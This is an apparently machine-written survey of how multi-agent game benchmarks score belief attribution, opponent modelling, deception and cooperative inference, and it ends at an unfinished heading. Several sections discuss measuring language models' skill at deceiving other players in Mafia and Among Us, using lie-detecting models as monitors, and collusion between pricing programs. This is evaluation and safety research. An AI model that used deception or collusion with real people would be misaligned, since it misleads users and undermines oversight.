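# Separate scores for belief attribution, opponent modelling, deception and cooperative inference in multi-agent AI benchmarks

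## Multi-agent benchmarks and the four kinds of reasoning they call for

A multi-agent benchmark is a standard test in which an AI agent's result depends on what other agents know and do. Most of these agents are now large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and most of the tests are games such as poker, bargaining, team word puzzles and party games with hidden traitors. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, a multi-agent benchmark has no answer key, because a move that beats one opponent may lose to the next.

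Benchmark designers usually publish an aggregate score, a single number that combines performance across everything the game required, such as the share of games won. Some now also publish separate scores, each meant to measure one reasoning demand, or kind of reasoning that a task requires. Four demands recur in this work: belief attribution, opponent modelling, deception and cooperative inference.

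### How a language model plays a game

A language model reads and writes text, so the game must first be put into text. This is usually done with a loop, which *MindGames* (2026), the paper on a four-game competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, defines formally. A simulator holds the complete state of the game, including hidden information. Each turn, it sends the current player an observation, which is a written description of what that player is allowed to see. The model replies with an action in a prescribed format, the simulator updates the state, and the loop repeats. Players receive rewards only at the end of the game, typically +1 for winners and −1 for losers.

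If the state at turn t is s_t, player i receives the observation Ω_i(s_t). The function Ω_i differs between players, so two players in the same state read different descriptions of it, and each may have to work out what the other has read.

The opening message in the competition's version of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops, tells the model that it is Commander Alpha, with 20 units to spread over fields A, B and C, and that its answer must look like "[A4 B2 C2]". In one logged game, the model put seven units on A, seven on B and six on C. Models also make illegal moves, and platforms differ in how they handle them. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which a chess model loses the game after four failed attempts at a legal move. In the MindGames version of the prisoner's dilemma, the simulator replaces an illegal answer with "cooperate".

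### Theory of mind and the four demands

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to act on those attributions. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) traces the term to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Psychologists mostly test it in children with false-belief stories. In the best known, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Children are asked where Sally will look when she comes back. At around the age of four, they begin to answer correctly that she will look in the basket, even though the marble is no longer there.

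The story tests belief attribution, which is working out what another agent knows or believes, including what it gets wrong. Someone who finishes the milk after a flatmate has left for work uses it to predict that the flatmate, who thinks there is still some left, will come home without any. Attributions can also be nested. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, call "Where will Sally look for her marble?" a first-order question and "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" a second-order one.

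Opponent modelling requires both predicting how a particular agent will act and adapting one's own play to that prediction. For example, a tennis player might notice that her opponent serves wide when behind, and move over to cover the serve. Poker is the usual example among games. In Game Arena's poker matches, models can learn about their opponents because they see the full record of earlier hands within each run of 100, and the platform reveals both players' private cards after every hand. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) cautions that predicting the next action does not by itself show that a model is tracking an opponent's changing state. An opponent who always does the same thing is easy to predict without modelling their thinking.

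Deception is causing another agent to hold a false belief in order to gain by it. A used-car seller who knows the gearbox is failing but blames the noise on cold weather deceives the buyer. If the seller honestly suspects the weather, the same explanation misleads the buyer just as much but is not deception. Some benchmarks measure deception by counting false statements, while others measure whether the listener's beliefs changed.

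Cooperative inference, the last of the four, means choosing and interpreting signals on the assumption that sender and receiver share a goal and reason about each other. For example, a man at a dull party catches his partner's eye and glances at the clock. He chooses that signal because he expects her to understand it, and she works out what it means by asking herself why he would send it.

These definitions overlap. An agent that misjudges what its listener already believes will lie badly and give useless hints.

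### Hidden-role games

Hidden-role games, in which a small informed team hides inside a larger uninformed one, mix the four kinds of reasoning most thoroughly. In Mafia, also known as Werewolf, the minority secretly kills one player each night, and by day all the survivors debate and vote to eliminate a suspect. The majority may include a detective (or seer), who can check one player's allegiance each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player. The majority wins by eliminating the whole minority, and the minority wins once it equals the others in number.

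In Among Us, Crewmates move around a map completing small tasks while one or more Impostors pretend to do tasks and kill Crewmates. When somebody reports a body or presses the emergency button, the living players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by completing every task or ejecting every Impostor. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) uses a text version in which Impostors win by matching the Crewmates in number or by lasting until time runs out.

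In Avalon, players vote on which of them to send on a series of quests, and a hidden evil player on the team can make the quest fail. One good player, Merlin, knows who most of the evil players are but has to conceal it, because the evil side can still win at the end by correctly naming Merlin.

A single round of Mafia requires all four kinds of reasoning. Suppose six friends are playing. Ana and Ben are the mafia, Carla is the detective, Dan is the doctor, and Eve and Finn are ordinary villagers. During the first night, the mafia kill Finn, and Carla checks Ben and learns that he is mafia.

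In the morning, Carla realizes that Dan and Eve don't know she is the detective, so a bare accusation from her will sound like a guess (belief attribution). She announces her role and accuses Ben. This is also her way of asking whoever is the doctor to protect her that night, and Dan takes the hint without revealing himself (cooperative inference). Ben answers that he is the real detective and that he caught Carla (deception). Ana remembers from earlier evenings that Eve tends to side with the last speaker, so she keeps quiet until the end and then backs Ben (opponent modelling).

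Ana and Ben vote against Carla, Carla and Dan vote against Ben, and Eve casts the deciding vote. If she votes against Carla, two mafia face two villagers and the mafia win. If she votes against Ben, the game continues. In both cases, a benchmark's simulator would eventually record only a +1 or −1 for each player, not which of these steps produced that score.

### Codenames, Colonel Blotto and the iterated prisoner's dilemma

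Three other games recur, and each leans more heavily on one or two of the demands.

Two teams of two play Codenames on a board of 25 words. Each team's spymaster knows which words belong to the team and gives a one-word clue with a number, such as "metal 3". The spymaster's partner, the operative, then guesses which words the clue refers to. The first team to find all its words wins, and a team that picks the "assassin" word loses immediately.

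In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide equal numbers of troops among several battlefields. The player who sends more troops to a field takes it, and the player who takes the most fields wins the round. Every division can be beaten by another. For example, seven, seven and six loses to eight, eight and four. Winning over repeated rounds therefore depends on predicting how the particular opponent tends to divide troops.

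In the prisoner's dilemma, each player privately chooses to cooperate or defect. In MindGames, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. The iterated version repeats the choice, so players can build trust, punish and betray. MindGames uses three players, scores every pair separately, and allows a turn of free conversation before each decision.

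### Win rates, ratings and the choice of opponent

The simplest aggregate score is the win rate, the share of games an agent wins. Unlike the win rate, a rating accounts for the strength of the opponents, because it rises more when a win was less expected.

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number and turns the gap between two numbers into an expected result. For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

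E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points thus means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 200 means winning about 76% of the time. After each game the rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how far ratings move. With K at 32, a favourite who leads by 200 points gains about 8 points for winning, while the underdog would gain about 24. Benchmarks often skip the game-by-game updates and fit all the ratings at once to the full table of results, using the Bradley–Terry statistical model. Game Arena does this for chess, and *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) does it for 18 competitive social games.

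TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers built for matching players in online games, follows the same principle but stores both an estimate of each player's skill, which starts at 25, and a measure of uncertainty about it, which starts at 25/3. A surprising result shifts the estimate further than an expected one. TrueSkill also handles teams and games with more than two players, which plain Elo does not fit well. Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) preferred it to Elo for *TextArena*, a collection of text games on which MindGames is built, partly because it reached a reliable estimate faster in their experiments.

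Neither kind of rating corrects for the luck of drawing a stronger role in a game with unequal sides. In the MindGames data, agents won more often than their own average when they drew the mafia role. A role-conditioned score avoids this problem by counting only games in which the agent held a given role.

A model's score also depends on which models it plays with. In self-play it plays with copies of itself, and in cross-play with different models. In cooperative games, the two can give very different scores. Mirakhor reports results for Hanabi, a card game in which partners see each other's cards but not their own and can score at most 25 points together. Agents trained by one method averaged 23.9 points with copies of themselves but 3.1 with agents from separate training runs of the same method, because each run had developed its own conventions that other agents couldn't interpret. In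 competitive games, the problem with self-play is that a model's opponent has the same blind spots it does. For this reason, the main tournament run by He and colleagues excludes self-play and has every model play every role against the other models.

### From false-belief stories to separate scores

The first theory-of-mind tests for language models came from psychology. Designers wrote or generated stories like the one in the Sally-Anne test and asked the model where a character would look for an object. Chen and colleagues describe how the stories grew harder, moving from first-order to fourth-order questions and from short narratives to long conversations. The results started a dispute that continues. Michal Kosinski reported that large models passed false-belief tasks and argued that one must either credit them with theory of mind or give up the tests. Tomer Ullman, who had found that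 small changes to the stories made models answer incorrectly, replied that one can keep the tests and still distrust a model that passes them. One reason for distrust, given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that the classic stories and their answers are all over the internet and so probably in the training data.

A second complaint was that the model in these tests only answers questions about characters and never has to interact with anyone. Game benchmarks addressed this. *AvalonBench* (2023) had language models discuss and vote in Avalon, *LLMArena* (2024) ranked them across several games with TrueSkill, and Guertler and colleagues launched TextArena in 2025 with more than 57 games. Rankings were based on wins. TextArena also offered a profile of ten skills, including bluffing and theory of mind, but it computed the profile by tagging each game with skills and averaging the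 ratings. A model that won a game tagged "bluffing" therefore got credit for bluffing even if it hadn't bluffed.

Designers who have tried since 2025 to score the demands separately have divided the scores in different ways. MindGames uses a different game for each group of demands. In each hidden-role game, He and colleagues rate the two sides separately, while Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rate each role in Werewolf. Others score particular kinds of behaviour within a game. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, compared 18 models on producing and detecting deception. WOLF, a 2025 Werewolf test summarised in *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), measures the same two abilities separately. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) reports how readily a model defects, how well it deceives and how accurately it accuses.

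The most direct approach is to question the agents during play. Mirakhor does this before and after each discussion in Among Us and derives eight metrics from the agents' elicited beliefs, which are the probabilities that an agent states or that a program reads from its output. *Beyond Successful Play* applies a similar idea to repeated games. It matches models with opponents whose update rules are known in advance and scores the models' forecasts separately from their winnings.

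## Why designers object to a single score

*MindGames* calls for benchmarks to score belief attribution, opponent modelling, deception and cooperative inference separately instead of giving one combined score. However, it pools three of its four games into a single ranking, so the objection evidently allows exceptions.

The objection to a single score combines four claims. Strengths cancel out weaknesses in an average. An agent can win in several ways. A developer can't tell from a total what to repair. And the abilities matter differently for safety, because a good liar and a good lie detector require different precautions. The claims are independent, and some are stronger than others.

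### Strengths that cancel out weaknesses

Suppose two agents take tests of belief attribution, opponent modelling, deception and cooperative inference, each with a maximum score of 1. The first agent scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and the second scores 0.6 on every test. Both average 0.6, even though the first is much better at modelling other players and much worse at deceiving them.

Those numbers are invented, but *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives a real case from image recognition. A program that classified faces as male or female was right 90% of the time overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

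Economists who build country rankings call this problem compensation. One remedy is to use the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so a single score near zero drags the result down. A 2008 handbook on composite indicators by the OECD and the European Commission compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an ordinary average of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The two invented agents have geometric means of 0.45 and 0.6.

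In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) reports that GPT-5's scores on ten cognitive tests had an ordinary average of 58% and a geometric mean of 16%. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, which would have made the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced that score with one millionth. The 16% is sensitive to that choice, since one hundredth would have given about 40%.

A different average also doesn't show which ability is weak. If the first agent's scores for belief attribution and deception were swapped, its geometric mean would still be 0.45, even though the agent would now be good at deceiving others and poor at working out what they believe. The handbook counts it as an advantage that the geometric mean gives low scorers more reason to improve their worst indicator, but a low score isn't always a fault. The first agent's worst indicator is deception, so a developer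 who wanted a higher ranking would have more reason to train it to deceive than to improve its belief attribution. Raising its deception score from 0.1 to 0.2 would lift the geometric mean from 0.45 to 0.53, while a perfect score for belief attribution would lift it only to 0.46.

The complaint about compensation applies most directly to ratings that pool several games or tests. Within one game, the rules determine how far one ability can make up for another, so a win rate is not an average of the four abilities. In Mafia, for example, an ordinary villager can play well without lying, but a mafia player who can't lie will usually lose. The complaint also matters only if models are better at some of the four abilities than others. If the same models did well on all four, an average would lose very little information.

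### Several routes to the same win

In the Mafia example, Eve has the deciding vote between Carla, the real detective, and Ben, who is lying. The simulator records the same result whether Eve votes against Ben because she has worked out that a real detective would have spoken up sooner, because she dislikes his tone, or because she tossed a coin.

*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) explains why even a correct answer about someone's beliefs is ambiguous. It divides theory of mind into two steps. An agent must first decide whether it needs to think about other minds, and how deeply to nest its attributions, and then draw the right inference at that depth. A wrong answer might come from a failure at either step, while an agent that never considered anyone's beliefs might still answer correctly if the task didn't require it. Success is good evidence of theory of mind only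 if the task can't be solved without it, and even then the agent may have exploited an accidental pattern in the material.

Burnell and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses but was relying on the backgrounds and on watermarks that named the source of the picture. Researchers could discover this only by looking at individual images, because the overall accuracy was high.

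In the MindGames data on multi-agent play, agents may have reached similar ratings by different routes. The organisers converted each agent's messages in Secret Mafia, their version of the game, into lists of numbers representing the messages' meaning, then averaged the lists for each agent and compared the averages. An agent called Tungsten, rated 23.8, wrote very differently from three others near it in the ranking, including the leader at 27.2. This shows that agents with different styles can reach similar ratings, but not that they used different abilities, because the comparison covers only what the agents wrote and not how they arrived at it.

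Separate scores reduce this ambiguity but do not remove it. Wagner and colleagues took two benchmarks made up entirely of belief questions and asked models how many layers of belief each question involved. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was almost always right. The researchers conclude that the wording of the questions gives away the first step, so the benchmarks mainly test the second. A model could therefore earn a high belief-attribution score and still fail, in a real conversation, to notice that the other person's beliefs matter.

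### What a test of "social reasoning" measures

Designers often attach a broad label such as "social reasoning" to a rating. Social reasoning is what psychologists call a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. A good score is good evidence of the ability when construct validity is high, but may reflect something else when it is low, such as skill at following the game's formatting rules.

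Three of the ways researchers check construct validity bear on "social reasoning". Content validity requires a test to cover all the important parts of the ability. A Colonel Blotto rating would fail as a measure of social reasoning because the players never communicate. Convergent validity requires different tests of the same ability to agree, so a deception test in Werewolf and another in Among Us should rank models in roughly the same order. Discriminant validity requires a test to correlate less strongly with tests of other things than with tests of the same ability. If deception scores rose and fell exactly with chess scores, the deception test would probably not be measuring deception in particular.

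Many benchmarks fall short of these standards. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. In 61.2% of them, the designers defined the tested ability as a composite of several parts. Of the benchmarks that offered a definition, almost half used a contested one. Only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because the reviewers often disagreed. On 46 papers that two people reviewed independently, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

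Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part of a composite ability separately, and testing incidental skills such as formatting on their own. In Colonel Blotto, for example, a model might divide its troops cleverly and still lose because it misplaced the brackets.

*Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem starts earlier, when designers don't say what they think the ability they are testing consists of. Psychologists usually divide theory of mind into a cognitive part, which deals with beliefs, knowledge and intentions, and an affective part, which deals with emotions. False-belief stories test only the cognitive part, but researchers have treated high scores on them as evidence of theory of mind in general. The paper calls this a "validity illusion".

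As a remedy, they propose a short four-part form, the Theory Trace Card, for designers to publish with a benchmark. The middle column of the table summarizes the card they wrote for Michal Kosinski's false-belief tests, and the right-hand column shows the same form filled in for an imaginary Mafia benchmark.

| Part of the card | Kosinski's false-belief tests | Mafia win rate with the label "social reasoning" |
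|---|---|---|
| Theory | Theory of mind, with a cognitive and an affective part | Social reasoning as four demands |
| Components exercised | Belief tracking only | Possibly all four, in proportions that vary with the role |
| Task and scoring | Short stories; a story counts only if the model answers every question about it correctly | Complete games; +1 for a win, −1 for a loss |
| Inference and limitations | Supports claims about belief tracking in short texts, not about emotions or cues such as gaze | Supports claims about winning Mafia against these opponents |

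The card makes a label that is too broad easy to spot, but it doesn't show that a narrower one is accurate. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions on a card may be wrong and that two people may fill it in differently. Designers who replace "social reasoning" with four subscores therefore have four labels to justify instead of one. A benchmark that reports an untested "deception score" may mislead readers more than one that reports only how often each model won.

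### What a developer can repair

One MindGames team improved its agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. Two of the six players in each game are mafia, so if the agent had done as badly in the other roles as it did as a villager, its overall win rate before the improvement would have been about 41%. That figure would make the agent look mediocre in every role, although it nearly always won as mafia and usually lost as a villager. The team could see from the breakdown by role that the villager play needed work.

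Designers object to a single score because it doesn't show why an agent failed. An agent playing a villager can lose by misjudging what others know, failing to persuade them, or making illegal moves. Wagner and colleagues also distinguish considering other players' beliefs from reasoning about them, and failures at these two steps need different repairs. An agent that forgets to consider those beliefs may only need a reminder in its instructions, but one that considers them and reasons badly needs to reason better.

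Still, developers can learn a lot from a total score. Another team gave its agent an extra layer for memory and deduction, and the win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. The team then trained the model on examples from a stronger model, kept the same layer, and the win rate rose to 45%. The team could tell from the win rate alone that the layer had hurt the untrained model and that the training had worked.

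A total score is therefore useful for checking whether a fix worked, but little help in deciding what to try next. In2AI, the team that came first in the three-game ranking, used more than wins to train its model. It rewarded the model for the share of Colonel Blotto rounds it won, as well as for winning the match. When a game ended early, the team worked out which player was responsible. It also judged each Codenames clue by the guesses that followed.

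### Abilities that call for different precautions

Models with the same high win rate in Werewolf can differ in how well they deceive and how well they detect deception. If a model wins by deceiving the other players, its developers may want to check its claims and limit where people can use it. If it wins by catching liars, they might use it to monitor other models. If it lies well but believes everything it hears, it is a danger to others and easy to deceive.

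Some safety researchers already treat these abilities as separate subjects for testing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls for evaluations of models' cooperative capabilities and, separately, for tests of dangerous ones such as manipulation and collusion. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) argues for "differential progress", or advancing skills that reliably make people better off ahead of skills that could just as easily harm them. If a benchmark adds both kinds of skill into one score, nobody can use that score to tell whether such a policy is working.

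However, these skills may be hard to separate cleanly. Dafoe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that many of the abilities that make an agent a good partner may also help it coerce others through threats or force. Understanding what others want helps an agent cooperate with them, but also reveals their weaknesses. To communicate with partners it can't fully trust, an agent must learn to send messages they will believe and to recognise when they are lying, which are skills a liar also needs. The ability to bind itself to a course of action makes both an agent's promises and its threats credible.

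Cooperation itself can also be harmful. Dafoe and colleagues mention pricing programs that may learn to keep prices high together without exchanging messages. A high score for cooperative inference might be worrying in programs that are supposed to compete, even if it would be welcome in an assistant that works with people.

Training the good skills without the bad ones may also be hard because agents often learn to cooperate within a group as a result of that group's competition with others. Dafoe and colleagues leave open whether anyone can improve the good skills separately, but they suggest some advances that might favour cooperation, including reputation systems, trusted mediators and hardware that verifies what an agent has observed.

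This overlap weakens the idea that a benchmark can sort abilities into safe and dangerous ones, but the case for reporting them separately still stands, and one of Dafoe and colleagues' own arguments strengthens it. They expect that when everyone gets better at coercion, the effects will largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both improve remain evenly matched. If the same is true of lying and lie detection, the danger comes from a gap between the two, and only a benchmark that scores both can show whether detection is keeping up.

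They also ask for ways to test an agent's disposition to coerce, as opposed to its ability. A model that can lie well but almost never does presents a different problem from one that lies badly but whenever it can. A deception score that combines skill with willingness could hide this difference, just as a single total hides differences between abilities.

### The case for one number

Subscores require more data than a total because each needs a large enough sample of its own. The MindGames offline test includes 96 games of Secret Mafia for each new agent. If the agent wins half of them, its win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. But the agent plays the detective in only 16 of those games, so the margin for its win rate in that role is almost 25 points. Reducing that to 10 points would take 576 games in total.

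More scores also mean more accidental findings. If two models are equally good at everything and a researcher compares them on four independent subscores, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With eight subscores, it is about 34%. Burnell and colleagues, who favour detailed breakdowns, warn about this and recommend deciding in advance which features to examine.

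Having many scores also makes it easier to cherry-pick. A company whose model is third overall can advertise a subscore on which it leads. A single score prevents this only if its formula is fixed beforehand, because the choice of weights can also change the ranking. In the OECD and European Commission handbook, South Korea ranks anywhere from second to sixth on the same technology data, depending on the weighting method. With a win rate in a single game, the designer can't adjust the weights afterwards because they come from the rules of the game.

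Finally, real tasks require the abilities in combination. A negotiator has to work out what the other side believes, predict its next offer and find common ground in the same conversation. An agent might pass a separate test of each ability and still fail to use what it knows about the other side's beliefs when it makes an offer. The handbook gives an analogy from ecology, where several acidifying pollutants together damage plants much more than the sum of their separate effects, so adding up individual measurements understates the damage. Bean and colleagues likewise accept that a combined measure can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

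### Ranking, diagnosis and risk assessment

Whether a single score or separate subscores are better depends on what the reader has to decide. A single score with a margin of error is best for ranking models or choosing one for a job that resembles the game. Subscores add little unless the job relies on one skill much more than the game does.

A developer diagnosing a weak model needs the breakdown, preferably with records of individual games. Noise is less of a problem here, because the developer can check a low subscore by examining the games behind it and running more of them. The developer can then use the total to check whether the repair worked. The MindGames organisers recommend publishing scores for each role alongside the overall figures.

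Risk assessment gives the strongest reason to keep the scores separate. A high deception score is a warning even if the model plays Codenames badly, so averaging it with the Codenames score makes no sense. Burnell and colleagues suggest weighing the resources a detailed analysis requires against the consequences of a failure. This justifies testing a model on many more games if it will handle money or advise vulnerable people than if it will only play games.

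Risk assessors also need to know which abilities nobody has tested. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues warn that organisations tend to take a good score under a heading such as "theory of mind" or "empathy" as a sign that someone has dealt with the corresponding risks. They cite Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, which the US National Eating Disorder Association withdrew in 2023 after it gave users advice on losing weight. They do not link that failure to any benchmark score, so the case illustrates the possible harm but does not show that a misleading label caused it.

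## Belief attribution: asking what another agent knows or believes

Designers measure belief attribution by giving two agents different information, asking the tested model what one of them believes, and comparing the answer with what that agent must believe, given what it has seen.

The test can detect belief attribution only if Sally lacks information that the model has. If she stayed in the room and watched Anne move the marble, a model could correctly answer "the box" by reporting where the marble is, without considering Sally. In the actual test she misses the move, so a model that only tracks the marble gets the answer wrong.

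Psychologists also ask control questions, such as where the marble was at the start and where it is now. A child who gets these wrong has lost track of the story, so a wrong answer about Sally is not evidence about theory of mind.

Checking an answer against the truth is easy in a story, because the author has decided what each character saw. It is harder in a game, because the simulator's log records who the impostor is but not whom another player suspects. The designer has to infer that from the player's vote or ask the player, whose answer may be unreliable if it is also a language model.

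### False-belief stories and small changes to them

The early stories used to test language models followed templates in which one character moves an object while another is away. Templates leave patterns in the answers. If the correct answer is usually the first container in the story, a model can score well by always naming the first container. According to *Jev-ToM* (2026), ToMi, a 2019 collection, controlled for patterns that had let models solve earlier tasks without reasoning about beliefs.

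Small changes to a story are a tougher check. Suppose Anne's box is made of glass and the rest of the story is unchanged. Sally can see the marble when she comes back, so she will look in the box. A model that tracks who can see what will change its answer, while one that has learned how these stories usually end will still answer "the basket". Tomer Ullman made changes of this sort in 2023 and exposed a problem that did not show up in the good average scores on the original stories.

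But the model may have failed only because it overlooked the word "glass". A control question about the box would show whether it had.

The classic tasks are now easy for most models. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. Average accuracy was 90% to 100% on most questions of the kinds used in earlier benchmarks. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) covers Sally-Anne tests of models that write out intermediate steps before answering, and credits that reasoning with making the models more robust. But scores this close to the maximum can't separate good models from one another, and they don't show whether the models understand the stories or have just seen thousands of them.

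### Belief as one category among several

False beliefs are only a small part of what psychologists study as theory of mind. *ToMBench* (2024) sorted the rest using ATOMS, a framework psychologists had developed to analyse tests for young children. ATOMS has seven categories: emotions, desires, intentions, percepts, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal communication, such as sarcasm.

The headings "percepts", "knowledge" and "belief" can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a colleague missed a meeting at which the team moved a deadline. What he saw and heard falls under percepts, whether he knows the new deadline falls under knowledge, and his conviction that the old one still holds falls under belief. Belief attribution covers both knowledge and belief, and it depends on percepts because people mostly know about what they have seen or heard.

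ToMBench used eight kinds of psychological task to test 31 abilities, which Chen and colleagues point out came from every ATOMS heading except percepts. Its designers wrote the questions from scratch to keep them out of existing training data. They used multiple choice so that nobody had to judge the answers, but a correct choice does not show how the model arrived at it.

Tong and colleagues extended this approach to 46 tasks and 8,513 items, and added percepts. Each question tests one ability, so researchers can count a model's errors about beliefs separately from its errors about, say, emotions. Every question has four options, and each model answered it five times with the options in different orders.

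The best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored over 80% overall, but their performance was very uneven. Most scores on emotions, desires and non-literal communication fell between 80% and 95%. Strong and weak models differed much more on beliefs and knowledge, where scores were about 15 points lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones. The median score on percepts was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

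A score below chance suggests that models tended to choose a particular wrong answer. Tong and colleagues think the models fail to separate their own view of a scene from another person's. Human annotators, by contrast, agreed on every percept question.

However, two features of the test setup make the 20% less reliable as a measure of ability. The models had to reply with a letter and no written working, which makes it harder to work out how a room looks from the other side. One spatial task also reuses just five scenes, changing only the nouns, so a model that misreads one layout will get many items wrong.

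The See-Know task bears more directly on belief attribution, because the model must judge whether someone knows about a thing from whether they have seen it. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on this task but 96% on a test of hidden emotions, which children master later. GPT-5.1 had also generated most of the benchmark's items from the researchers' examples, and the researchers revised or discarded items on which its answers differed from the annotators'. This would tend to raise its score, which makes the 62% more striking.

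### Listing every character's beliefs

A model can get the final answer right and still be wrong about what the characters believe. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also answer that Bob expects Alice to look in the basket. Bob didn't see her move the ball, so he should expect her to look in the box too.

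*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a benchmark should test the whole set of beliefs behind an answer. It gives models two tasks based on 895 stories from ToMBench. In the first, the model lists the facts of the story and the beliefs of every character, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. GPT-5 compares this list with a reference list.

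The score for the first job combines precision (P), the share of the model's statements that match the reference, with recall (R), the share of the reference that the model covers:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In one story, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office that a colleague, Xiao Li, occupies. A model listed six statements, all of which matched the reference. The reference also had six, but the model missed the statement that the two are colleagues. Precision is therefore 1, recall is 5/6, and F1 is about 0.91.

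For the second job, the model receives the reference list and labels each statement in seven ways. It marks how many layers of belief the statement involves, whether it is true, whether the information is private, shared or public, and whether the story states or implies it. The other labels cover what the belief is about, how the character acquired it, and any special circumstances, such as deception.

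The best F1 score was 61.6%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best labelling accuracy was 86.0%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models were better at extracting the facts of a story than at working out which characters knew them. When labelling, they scored only 56% to 75% on deciding whether information was private, shared or public. Extra layers of belief did not always make labelling harder, as accuracy was 72.2% for beliefs about the world and 75.3% for beliefs about other people's beliefs.

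One of the seven labels, whether a statement involves special circumstances, is nearly useless for comparing models. About 92% of statements involve none, so a program that always gives that answer scores 91.5%, while the best model scored 93.0%.

The F1 scores are also less precise than they look. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its lists for 21 other stories scored only 72.9% against human ones. 100% is therefore not a realistic target, which makes a score of 61.6% better than it seems. Replacing GPT-5 with another model as judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points but hardly changed the ranking.

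Bawatneh and colleagues also gave the models ToMBench's multiple-choice questions about the same stories and got a different ranking. Gemma-3 27B came second of nine at extracting beliefs but last at answering questions. They conclude that the two tests capture different aspects of performance, but the difference in rankings depends heavily on Gemma. The rank correlation between the two tests' scores is 0.40, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but without Gemma it is 0.81. Gemma's low score on the questions may be due to something incidental, such as the answer format. Individual cases are better evidence that the tests differ, because some models answered every question about a story correctly and still listed an absent character as knowing what had happened.

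### Stating a belief and using it

People usually work out what someone believes in order to predict what that person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests these two abilities separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier.

The researchers first ask the model whether Mary is aware of the mould, then ask it to predict whether she will pay or report the mould. Finally, they tell it that she paid and ask whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that nobody can see inside a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human checkers all accepted.

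Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Here are the results for four of the 21 models:

| Model | Is the character aware? | What will the character do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

Scores this far below 50% can't come from guessing. Claude 3 Haiku usually answered correctly that characters like Mary were unaware of the problem, but then predicted that they would act on it. When characters behaved in the only way that made sense to them, it usually called their behaviour unreasonable.

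Larger models did better but had the same weakness. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 all identified what the character knew in over 95% of cases, but scored at least 30% lower on predicting behaviour. Only o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored above 80% on behaviour (84.1%). Newer models have since replaced all of these.

A more charitable explanation is that a model may assume Mary is about to discover the mould, because readers expect every detail in a very short story to matter. But that expectation doesn't seem to mislead people in the same way, since Gu and colleagues found that they were more consistent across the three questions.

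A near-perfect score on belief questions doesn't guarantee that a model will use the beliefs it reports. *EnactToM* (2026) calls answering such questions "literal" theory of mind and acting on the answers "functional" theory of mind. It tests the functional kind by making agents coordinate physically. Similarly, in opponent modelling, a model may predict what a player will do without adapting to it.

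### Decrypto and two experiments on children

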